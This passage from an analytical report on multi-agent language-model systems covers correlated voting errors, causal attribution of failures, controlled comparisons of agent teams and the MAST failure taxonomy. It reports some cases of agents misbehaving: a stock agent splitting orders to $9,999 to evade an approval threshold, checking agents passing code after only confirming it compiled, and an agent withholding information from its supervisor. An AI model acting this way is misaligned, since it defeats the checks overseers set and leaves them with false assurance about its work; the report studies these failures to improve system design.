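where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. At $p=10\%$, an independent reviewer cuts the failure rate to 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 the rate is 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 it is back to 10%. Two agents built on the same model, with the same documents in front of them, are unlikely to be independent.

### Voters who share a mistake

Voting has the same weakness. Let three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

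$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=10.4\%.$$

If three agents all err on the same 20% of questions, their majority vote is also wrong on 20%, so the two extra agents add computation without improving accuracy.

A majority vote can even err more often than its members. Suppose that on 10% of questions only the first and second of three agents are wrong, on another 10% only the first and third, and on another 10% only the second and third. Each agent errs 20% of the time, but the majority errs 30% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority vote never errs more than twice as often as its average member.

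Patel and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Lyzr, rely heavily on voting. They calculate that five independent agents with a 5% error rate would together err 0.116% of the time, and they claim 3.4 errors per million for a version that adds agents, up to thirteen, when a vote is close. They also give a formula for correlated errors, $(1-\rho)P_{\text{ind}}+\rho p$, where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of independent voters, and conclude that a correlation of about 0.99 would be tolerable, but this doesn't follow. At the correlation of 0.08 that they report for agents from different model families, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The formula also doesn't hold in general. The three agents that err in pairs have a correlation of 0.375, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 14%, but their true error rate as a group is 30%.

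Adding voters helps only so far. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how many independent voters would produce a vote share as steady as that of $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}.$$

With a correlation $\gamma$ of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The majority can still be right when errors are correlated. If every agent is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, their errors are correlated, but a large enough committee still gets nearly everything right. A large committee fails on questions that each agent is more likely to get wrong than right. If those make up a tenth of the total, the committee will get that tenth wrong, and adding members won't help.

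*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. Comparing the vote with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, because an operator without an answer key may not know which model is best.

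Voting has also worked well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of maths problems from sampling several answers and taking the most common one, so the errors there must have been far from perfectly shared. Operators need to measure how correlated the errors are on their own task. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures this using votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and uses the result to choose how many votes to require when a false approval is worse than a false refusal.

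### More links and more orderings

Adding agents that talk to each other also adds ways for them to misunderstand each other. Four agents form 6 pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair has a 1% chance of a damaging misunderstanding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 6% with four agents and 36% with ten. If the ten are instead one orchestrator and nine workers that talk only to it, there are nine links and the chance is 9%.

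Timing adds far larger numbers. Two agents that take five steps each can interleave them in

$$\frac{10!}{5!\,5!}=252$$

ways, since any five of the ten places can go to the first agent. Three agents with five steps each can interleave in $15!/(5!)^3=756{,}756$ ways.

Most of these orderings will usually give the same result, but the order matters when one agent reads something that another changes. Suppose the evidence agent corrects the date of the leak at its third step, and the policy agent reads that date at its own third step. In exactly half of the 252 orderings, the policy agent reads the old date, yet both agents' histories look sensible. A developer who always tests with a fast evidence agent may never see the failure. A program that makes the policy agent wait for the correction removes all 126 bad orderings. These counts measure how much a tester would have to cover, but they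 don't predict how often a system fails, because the orderings aren't equally likely in practice.

### Old failures and new ones

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute in Australia, examines agents that a single organisation controls. According to the paper, interaction can make existing failures more or less common, and can also create failures no single agent could have. A fair way to tell these apart is to ask whether one agent doing all the work could have failed in the same way.

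Reid and colleagues give the example of a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A lone agent could also misread the chart and order the materials. The interaction matters here because each agent accepts the figure without checking it. Interaction would help in a different design, because an agent that compared the forecast with last year's sales would probably catch the error. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that voting or averaging can correct individual mistakes.

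In another example, a sales agent correctly predicts a surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent places a huge order, assuming that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Demand collapses as the consoles arrive. No agent misread anything, and either response would have been reasonable without the other, so the failure comes only from their combination.

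Conflicting aims can also produce a new failure. Reid and colleagues describe one agent meant to keep products in stock and another meant to keep cash free. When the cash agent requires approval for orders above \$10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of \$9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

Some cases belong to both groups. Suppose five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. A single agent would have missed the scheme too, but using five adds a new problem because their agreement gives false reassurance.

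Reid and colleagues invented these cases as illustrations. The cases prove that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe group, because one possible counterexample is enough to prove that. But invented cases can't show how often such failures happen.

### When correcting either agent changes nothing

Interaction also makes it harder to say what caused a failure. For example, the homeowner reported her leak seven days after finding it, and her endorsement allows 14. Suppose an earlier version allowed only five, and both the policy agent and the evidence agent quote that version. The orchestrator refuses a claim if either report puts the customer past the deadline. Let $A=1$ if the policy agent's report is outdated, $B=1$ if the evidence agent's is, and $R=1$ if the orchestrator refuses. Then $R=A\lor B$, so either outdated report is enough to cause a refusal.

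An investigator corrects the policy agent's report, leaves the evidence agent's unchanged and reruns the orchestrator, which still refuses the claim. She restores the first report, corrects the second, and gets another refusal. Correcting both would get the claim paid, but neither report alone passes the but-for test, which is based on what would have happened without the supposed cause. This is overdetermination, which Andreas and Günther (2022) call troublesome for accounts of causation that rely on this test.

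Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more careful definition of an actual cause, meaning what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events like it. The version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows the investigator to hold some other facts at their actual values. A set of events is a cause if changing it would then have prevented the outcome and changing only part of it would not. Here the two outdated reports together are the cause, and each report is part of it. According to the paper, what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. Under the two earlier versions, each report is a cause by itself.

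Freezing facts makes a difference if the orchestrator stops early. Suppose it reads the policy agent's report, refuses the claim immediately and never opens the evidence agent's report. If the policy agent's report had been correct, the orchestrator would have opened the evidence agent's report and refused anyway, so neither report passes the but-for test still. But if the investigator freezes the fact that the evidence agent's report stayed unopened, correcting the policy agent's report gets the claim paid, so the policy agent's report is a cause and the unopened report isn't.

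Shapley values come from the theory of games, where they divide a total among the players. Add the faulty reports one at a time, in every possible order, and give each report the average change it makes. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the faults in $S$ lead to a refusal and 0 otherwise, report $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

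where $N$ is the set of all the reports. In the order $A$, $B$, the policy agent's report causes the refusal and the evidence agent's adds nothing. In the order $B$, $A$, the positions reverse. Each report gets one half.

The table adds a case in which the orchestrator refuses only when both reports put the customer past the deadline.

| Test | Either is enough, both read | Either is enough, only the policy agent's read | Both needed |
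|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither alone | Neither alone | Each |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | The pair together | The policy agent's | Each |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. They always add up to the whole loss, which is useful for dividing a bill, but the operator can't tell from them whether one correction would have been enough. They also assign half the refusal to a report that nobody opened.

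Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does separate the first case from the last. An event's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before that event alone would decide the outcome. Each outdated report has a degree of ½ when either is enough, and 1 when both are needed. In an 11–0 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before her vote mattered. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1. These degrees needn't add up to 1, so an insurer couldn't use them directly to divide a loss.

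In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested some of these ideas on simulated payments with deliberately planted faults. Repairing one fault at a time found the cause when a single fault was responsible or two were jointly necessary. When either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, it found neither. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss found every cause, with an average of 2.3 reruns per case. Shapley values also found every cause but took an average of 280.1 reruns. Where Sharma hadn't planted the faults, only 5.6% of losses from faulty message delivery could not be removed by any single repair. The simulation used fixed programs with no language model, so this rate may be quite different for real agents.

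### What the causal tests assume

All these tests depend on what the investigator includes in her model. If both agents took the outdated clause from one file, replacing the file would correct both reports and get the claim paid. The file is then a but-for cause, but she will find it only if her model includes it as something she can change. In Sharma's tests, a method that could change only the agent's actions attributed every loss caused by dropped or delayed messages to the agent. Attribution benchmarks that require one responsible agent and step have a similar restriction.

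The result also depends on which steps she reruns. If the evidence agent had copied the clause from the policy agent's message, correcting that message and rerunning every later step would fix both reports. If she kept the evidence agent's original report instead, she would not see that the correction fixes it too. More generally, Qi and colleagues point out that an agent's effect often passes through other agents' later responses.

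Even a complete model may not match people's judgements about causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that the model's equations also need a theory of what is normal. The orchestrator's rule is also a but-for cause of the refusal, since the claim would have been paid if the rule had required a check of the current policy. But if that rule was standard practice, most people would still blame the outdated clause.

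The test is also hard to run. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to messages between agents. Its answers are exact only if every component can repeat its behaviour exactly and agents influence each other only through recorded messages. If one agent changes a shared database and another reads it, the second condition fails unless the software logs the interaction. Finding actual causes is also NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of messages grows.

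Models that run on a provider's servers usually don't meet the condition of exact repetition. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that their outputs can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. Shah's method therefore reruns each step many times and compares how often the run fails. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. For this reason, Shah looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the failure rate. He tested the method on small artificial cases with known causes. The method excludes real tools with side effects, such as one that sends a payment.

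Sometimes the investigator can't establish the facts she needs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom fires the fatal shot. If nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the average of his possible degrees of responsibility. In the insurance claim, if the investigator thinks it equally likely that the orchestrator needed one outdated report or both, the same calculation gives each agent's report a degree of blame of ¾, halfway between ½ and 1.

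## Controlled experiments on adding agents

To learn whether a single agent would make fewer wrong refusals than a team, an insurer needs a test that gives both the same tasks and changes as little else as possible. Finding the cause of one wrong refusal isn't enough. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of experiment to test the common assumption that "more agents are better". The first version of their paper, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and a 2026 revision covered 260.

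A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). The first version combined nine models, five arrangements and four benchmarks. The arrangements were a single agent and the four topologies described earlier, which usually had three workers. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average results on the original benchmarks, with each team's change relative to the single agent.

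| Benchmark | Work | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across several websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.7% | Independent, −11% |
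| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.0% | Independent, −70.0% |

The centralised team raised the success rate on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the independent team lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task splits into separate parts. In one financial example, a single agent searched for merger news, then for company filings, and spent five more turns without covering the topic adequately. A centralised team gave news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. In PlanCraft, however, each crafting step uses up materials. The right next step depends on exactly what remains, so agents can't easily work out separate steps in parallel.

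To estimate how useful the agents' messages were, the researchers sampled ten pieces of reasoning from before the agents shared their findings and ten from after, and measured how much uncertainty about success had fallen. On Finance Agent, larger drops in uncertainty were associated with larger gains over the single agent (a correlation of 0.71). On PlanCraft the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance.

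This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark for complexity, and Finance Agent and PlanCraft got almost the same score, 0.407 and 0.419. The score depended partly on how badly teams had done on the benchmark, so using it to predict their performance is circular. A direct test would vary how easily a single task can be divided.

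### Equal computing and equal information

Kim and colleagues state that they gave every arrangement the same total number of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), averaging 4,800 per trial. Other figures in the paper seem to conflict with this. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same success rate across the four benchmarks, 46.6% and 46.3%, so with equal tokens their success per thousand tokens should also have been nearly the same. The paper reports values of 67.7 and 21.5, which would mean the centralised team used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed, since a single agent could take 10 steps, while a centralised team's three workers could each take three steps in each of five rounds, or 45 in total.

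If the teams did have more compute, some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from that. Their losses on PlanCraft would look worse. Kim and colleagues attribute those losses to teams using a fixed budget for messages instead of reasoning, but a team that used three times the tokens and still did worse must also have had some other problem.

A comparison can also go wrong when one side has more information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a result by Ao and colleagues that if two designs differ in how they coordinate and also in what they can retrieve or how much text they can read, their scores don't show which difference mattered. Equal access to tools doesn't solve this completely. Three financial workers may run more searches and read more filings than a single agent with the same search tool,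 and the single agent might have done as well with the same filings.

The source of the gain can matter even to an operator who only wants better answers. If it came from reading more documents, letting one agent search for longer could produce the same gain for less money, and would leave a single history to inspect.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They derived this from a regression, an equation fitted to the results that predicts success from 19 terms built from features such as the model's general ability and the number of tools. Let $P$ be the single agent's success rate and $n$ the number of agents. In the first version, the terms they used for the threshold were

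$$(0.063-0.408\,P)\log(1+n).$$

This is positive when $P$ is below $0.063/0.408=0.154$ and negative when $P$ is above it. That threshold is on the regression's standardised scale, and the paper converts it to a success rate of about 45%.

The revised version weakens this derivation. All 260 results come from six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark aren't independent. After an adjustment for this, the term that combines $P$ with the number of agents has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A separate correction for testing 19 terms at once gives 0.084. The single agent's success rate, as a term by itself, remains significant after both corrections, and Kim and colleagues cite this as confirmation of the threshold. But that term mainly reflects how easy a task is, and it could be significant even if extra agents helped equally at every level of single-agent success.

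The two added benchmarks provide more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench tests tasks on a computer's command line. The best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark where the single agent solved fewer than 45% of the tasks. In the nine combinations where the single agent solved 45% or more, the best team beat it in only one.

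Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so luck could account for much of the gain below the threshold. If the single agent and all four teams each had a 25% chance on every task, the best of four independent team scores would be about 10 percentage points above the single agent's on average. The actual average lead was 14 points, and luck probably contributed less than 10 of those because every arrangement attempted the same tasks. Above the threshold, picking the best of four also favoured the teams, but the best team still usually failed to beat the single agent. So the evidence that teams don't help a strong single agent is better than the evidence that they help a weak one.

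The 45% figure isn't a firm boundary. On Workbench the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the decentralised team still did slightly better. On PlanCraft the single agent also scored above 45%, but the task is highly sequential, so either factor could explain the losses there. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, which found that teams helped less as models improved. If that pattern holds, some teams that were worth using with 2025 models won't be with later ones.

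### What the factor of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The success rates they report show that independent teams do not fail 17 times as often as a single agent, so the factor is not a ratio of failure rates.

The first version defined amplification as a ratio of failure rates,

$$A=\frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

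where $E$ is the share of tasks that fail. Across the four original benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and the independent team 63.0%, so the ratio is 1.18. Even a team that failed every task would reach only 1.87. The revised version distinguishes this task-level measure from a trace-level one, and the 17.2 belongs to the second. Kim and colleagues calculated the trace-level factor by analysing the tokens in the recorded runs, but they give no formula for it.

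| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level ratio, calculated from success rates | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The two measures can disagree because an error in the trace can be corrected before it affects the result. For example, the evidence agent might give the wrong date for the kitchen leak, and two other agents might repeat it before the orchestrator checks the claims database and corrects it. The trace contains the error three times, but the claim still gets paid. The decentralised team had a trace-level factor of 7.8 but failed slightly less often than the single agent.

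Kim and colleagues also measured factual errors, using a checker for each benchmark. Teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer of these errors than the single agent on average, and independent teams made 4.6% more. Another reason not to read 17.2 as a failure rate is that, under the theory of unchecked parts, three workers can raise the chance of failure at most threefold.

The trace-level amplification factor also does little to predict success. In the first version, a term combining it with the number of tools was significant (p = 0.007), which suggested that errors do more damage when agents have many tools. With six benchmarks, the coefficient changed sign and was no longer significant (p = 0.332). A term combining the factor with the single agent's success rate has an uncorrected p-value of 0.022, but no amplification term remains significant after correction for testing 19 terms.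 The regression also uses only five amplification values, one per arrangement, and each is the same on every benchmark. Centralised and independent teams also differ in overhead and communication, and with so few values the regression can't easily separate the effect of amplification from the effects of those differences.

The full equation accounted for a little over a third of the variation in success on results left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). The first version of the paper reported 0.513 on four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues still report that the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases from benchmarks used to fit it. When they tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid team would be best.

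### Fewer old errors and one new kind

The claim that interaction multiplies the ways to fail concerns both the number and the kinds of errors. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their runs into four kinds. In the first three, an agent contradicts itself, lets small calculation errors build up, or leaves out something it had already established. The fourth, coordination failure, covers misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents with different versions of the facts.

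| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated calculation error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | None possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Interaction introduced coordination failures, such as misreading another agent's message, which a single agent can't have. But it also made the other three kinds of error less common when agents checked each other's work or an orchestrator checked it. The independent team had no coordination failures, and its other error rates were almost the same as the single agent's. The hybrid team had high rates of both coordination failures (12.4%) and calculation errors (26.4%). Connecting agents both to each other and to an orchestrator seems to have made the protocol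 too complicated for them to follow reliably.

Context omissions fell in the centralised and decentralised teams, even though handoffs can lose information. Omissions can also occur with a single long history, because the model may overlook information it contains. An orchestrator that compares several reports may detect an omission.

Kim and colleagues used the traces to count errors, but didn't test whether a person could use a trace to work out why a run had failed. A lower error rate for centralised teams therefore doesn't mean their remaining failures are easier to explain.

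### Larger teams and weaker members

The coordination overhead given earlier is a measure of extra turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the growth in turns $T$ with the number of agents $n$ as

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. It was fitted to averages from teams of at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. It also leaves out large differences between teams of the same size but different arrangements. For example, independent teams of three took 11.4 turns, while decentralised teams of three took 26.1.

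From this they conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Their tests of team size only partly support this. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro the decentralised team peaked with fewer and the centralised one gained little beyond five. The tests stopped at nine agents, so they don't show what happens in a system of a hundred, where designers would probably use layers or a shared ledger instead of having all the agents communicate directly.

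Kim and colleagues also tested teams of mixed ability on BrowseComp-Plus by putting weaker models in particular roles, though they didn't include deliberately faulty agents. A centralised team of only GPT-5 agents answered 34% of the questions correctly. The score fell to 21% when the much smaller GPT-5 nano was the orchestrator, and to 19% when GPT-5 nano filled the worker roles. Teams of Google's and Anthropic's models also did better with the stronger model in the worker roles than as orchestrator. This may be because an orchestrator can't recover evidence that its workers never found.

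Decentralised teams coped better with a weaker agent. Three GPT-5 agents scored 50%, and replacing one of them with GPT-5 nano gave 56%. On 100 questions, that difference is too small to show that the weaker agent helped, but there was no sign that it did harm. Across all the mixtures tested, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points above.

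A weak agent is an imperfect stand-in for a faulty one. GPT-5 nano may fail to find an answer, or give one so poor that the others ignore it. A faulty agent might instead confidently repeat a plausible falsehood, which the others would be more likely to accept. How well a topology contains that kind of fault depends on how its agents respond to bad input, which Yu and colleagues measured in their work on how errors spread.

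### Debate against simple voting

Some of the benefit of debate might come just from asking a model several times. A simple way to check is to compare debate with self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers that the same model generates independently.

*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) put more than 20 published methods into shared code, with the same inputs, model settings and scoring, and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming. These are the average scores for two openly available models.

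| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| One answer with written reasoning | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Voting by self-consistency | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Debate | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| AutoGen conversation | 53.8 | 57.6 |

Debate beat voting by 0.8 points with one model and lost by 0.2 with the other. Across the twenty comparisons, debate won eight, voting won five and seven were ties. Debate did better on the general knowledge and medical questions with both models, so reading another copy's argument may help there. With Qwen, voting did better on three of the four mathematics benchmarks and tied on the other. A second debate method, MAD, averaged a lower score than a single plain answer with both models.

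The methods still made different numbers of model calls, so this isn't an equal-budget test. It does show that most of debate's gain over a plain answer can be achieved without debate. On average, asking one model to write out its reasoning gave more than half of the gain with Llama and a third with Qwen. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Smit and colleagues, which also found that debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency and that debate's results depended heavily on the task and settings.

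Voting is also easier to explain than debate, because no copy changes its answer and an operator can count the votes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite work by Wynn and colleagues in which pressure to agree led debating models to drop correct minority views.

How researchers score answers can affect results more than the method they are testing. On a mathematics benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that the method MAV ranked first when a language model judged the answers and tenth under a set of fixed matching rules. Another method, AgentVerse, fell from 79.0 to 25.6 under a different set of rules. Those rules often rejected correct answers because of their format. The language-model judges agreed with people more than 98% of the time, while the best set of rules agreed with them only 65% of the time. Claims that a team beats a single agent by a few points are therefore weak if the two results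 come from papers that scored answers differently.

These were also mostly exam questions, which a model can answer without taking any actions. Kim and colleagues argue that voting works well on such questions because mistakes don't build up over many steps. Their decentralised teams, which debated while using tools, completed 47.7% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for the single agent, and took 3.6 times as many turns.

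### Results with newer models

Kim and colleagues repeated their web-search test, BrowseComp-Plus, with the three newer models. In the earlier test, independent teams had done 35% worse than single agents. With GPT-5.2 they still did worse, answering 35 of 100 questions correctly against 45 for single agents. They did slightly better than single agents with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40 against 36) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36 against 34). These small leads may be chance, but they don't support the idea that independent teams always do worse.

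Single agents using these models scored between 34% and 45%, while the best teams scored between 48% and 50%. Using a team therefore raised scores much more with either Gemini model than with GPT-5.2. All three models had the same score on the general ability index that Kim and colleagues used, so an operator couldn't have predicted this difference from the index and would have had to test a single agent on the task.

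Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of coordination more strictly. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five arrangements with the same tools, prompt template and output length limit. The agents estimated the probability of 100 real events from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. Web search was off, so no arrangement could do better by looking up more information. Total computing still varied with the design, and they counted it as part of what each design requires.

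They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. Suppose half of all events happen. A system that always answers 50% scores 0.25, with no reliability error and no resolution. A system that answers 100% for events that happen three times in four, and 0% for events that happen one time in four, also scores 0.25. It separates the events well but is badly overconfident. Two arrangements with the same overall score could therefore need different repairs.

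Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance how each arrangement would affect these parts, and three of their five predictions had the right direction. When they compared the overall results of the five arrangements in pairs, none of the ten differences remained significant after correction. The usual correction for ten comparisons lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.005, which is hard to reach with 100 questions, so a real difference of moderate size could easily have gone undetected.

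They also cite 2026 work by Xu and colleagues, in which simpler single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. That agrees with the results from Kim and colleagues, where no topology beat the single agent by more than about one percentage point on average across the four original benchmarks. The clear exception is Finance Agent, the benchmark where a team had the most to gain from splitting up the reading.

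## Failure catalogues built from recorded runs

To fix a team of agents, a developer needs to know what goes wrong during its runs, which a success rate doesn't show. Several research groups have read traces, named the faults and counted how often each kind occurred. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known catalogue, MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The paper's October 2025 version covers 1,642 traces from seven systems.

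### Reading 150 traces and labelling 1,642

Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without a preset list of categories. They described each fault in their own words and regrouped the descriptions until new traces revealed no new kinds of fault. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. If the six divided the traces equally, each trace took at least 48 minutes on average, which gives some idea of how long an operator might need to diagnose a failed run.

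To check that different people would apply the categories in the same way, three experts separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, on 15 traces in all. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The 0.88 was measured on a small set, with annotators who had just resolved their disagreements over the definitions. Human annotators reached 0.79 on traces from two systems that were not used to build the list.

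A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled the full collection. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but most failure modes are absent from most traces, and the reported figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.94 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.77. The model missed 23% of the faults the experts had marked, and about one in six of the faults it reported were ones the experts had not marked. Errors of that size probably don't change which modes are common, but they could easily distort the count for a rare one.

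Three systems, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 (the new name for AutoGen), produced 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, so the totals mostly describe simulated software companies and conversations about maths problems. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, but on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama. Developers have since moved to much stronger models, so these rates are not estimates for a system built in 2026.

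### Fourteen failure modes

The shares below add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the labels, not of the runs. One run can have several labels.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Ignoring a task requirement | 11.8% |
| | Losing recent history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
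| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

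Repetition is the most common failure mode. In one run of HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, the planning agent wrote the same analysis of a plotting bug twice, word for word. Agents sometimes also fail to stop when they should. An AG2 assistant correctly pointed out that a problem about ribbon gave no length and couldn't be solved, but the other participant told it to continue, and they repeated the exchange.

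Cemri and colleagues give a Wordle game, in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily, as an example of an ignored requirement. ChatDev wrote a program that drew on a fixed list of words. When the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one and added new errors.

Many checking agents only confirmed that code compiled or looked for leftover to-do comments, although they were instructed to check thoroughly. For example, a chess program passed ChatDev's review because it compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable.

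Withheld information is among the rarest labels, but it is the clearest example of a failure between agents. In a set of simulated phone apps, one agent had the required username format but didn't send it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing until the task failed.

### What the redesigns showed

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organise the agents, not just from weak models. They tested this by changing ChatDev while keeping the same model. First they rewrote the agents' instructions, partly so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Then they made the work loop back until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review. Success reached 40.6%.

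Those gains amount to three and five extra working programs on 32 tasks, which could be luck. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. The loop also gives the agents more attempts, so the extra computation may explain part of its gain.

A larger test on AG2 used 200 maths problems and six repetitions. Clearer instructions with a checking step raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change added nearly five points. But an instruction to check the answer would probably help a lone agent too, so the gain from clearer instructions isn't evidence that interaction had been the problem.

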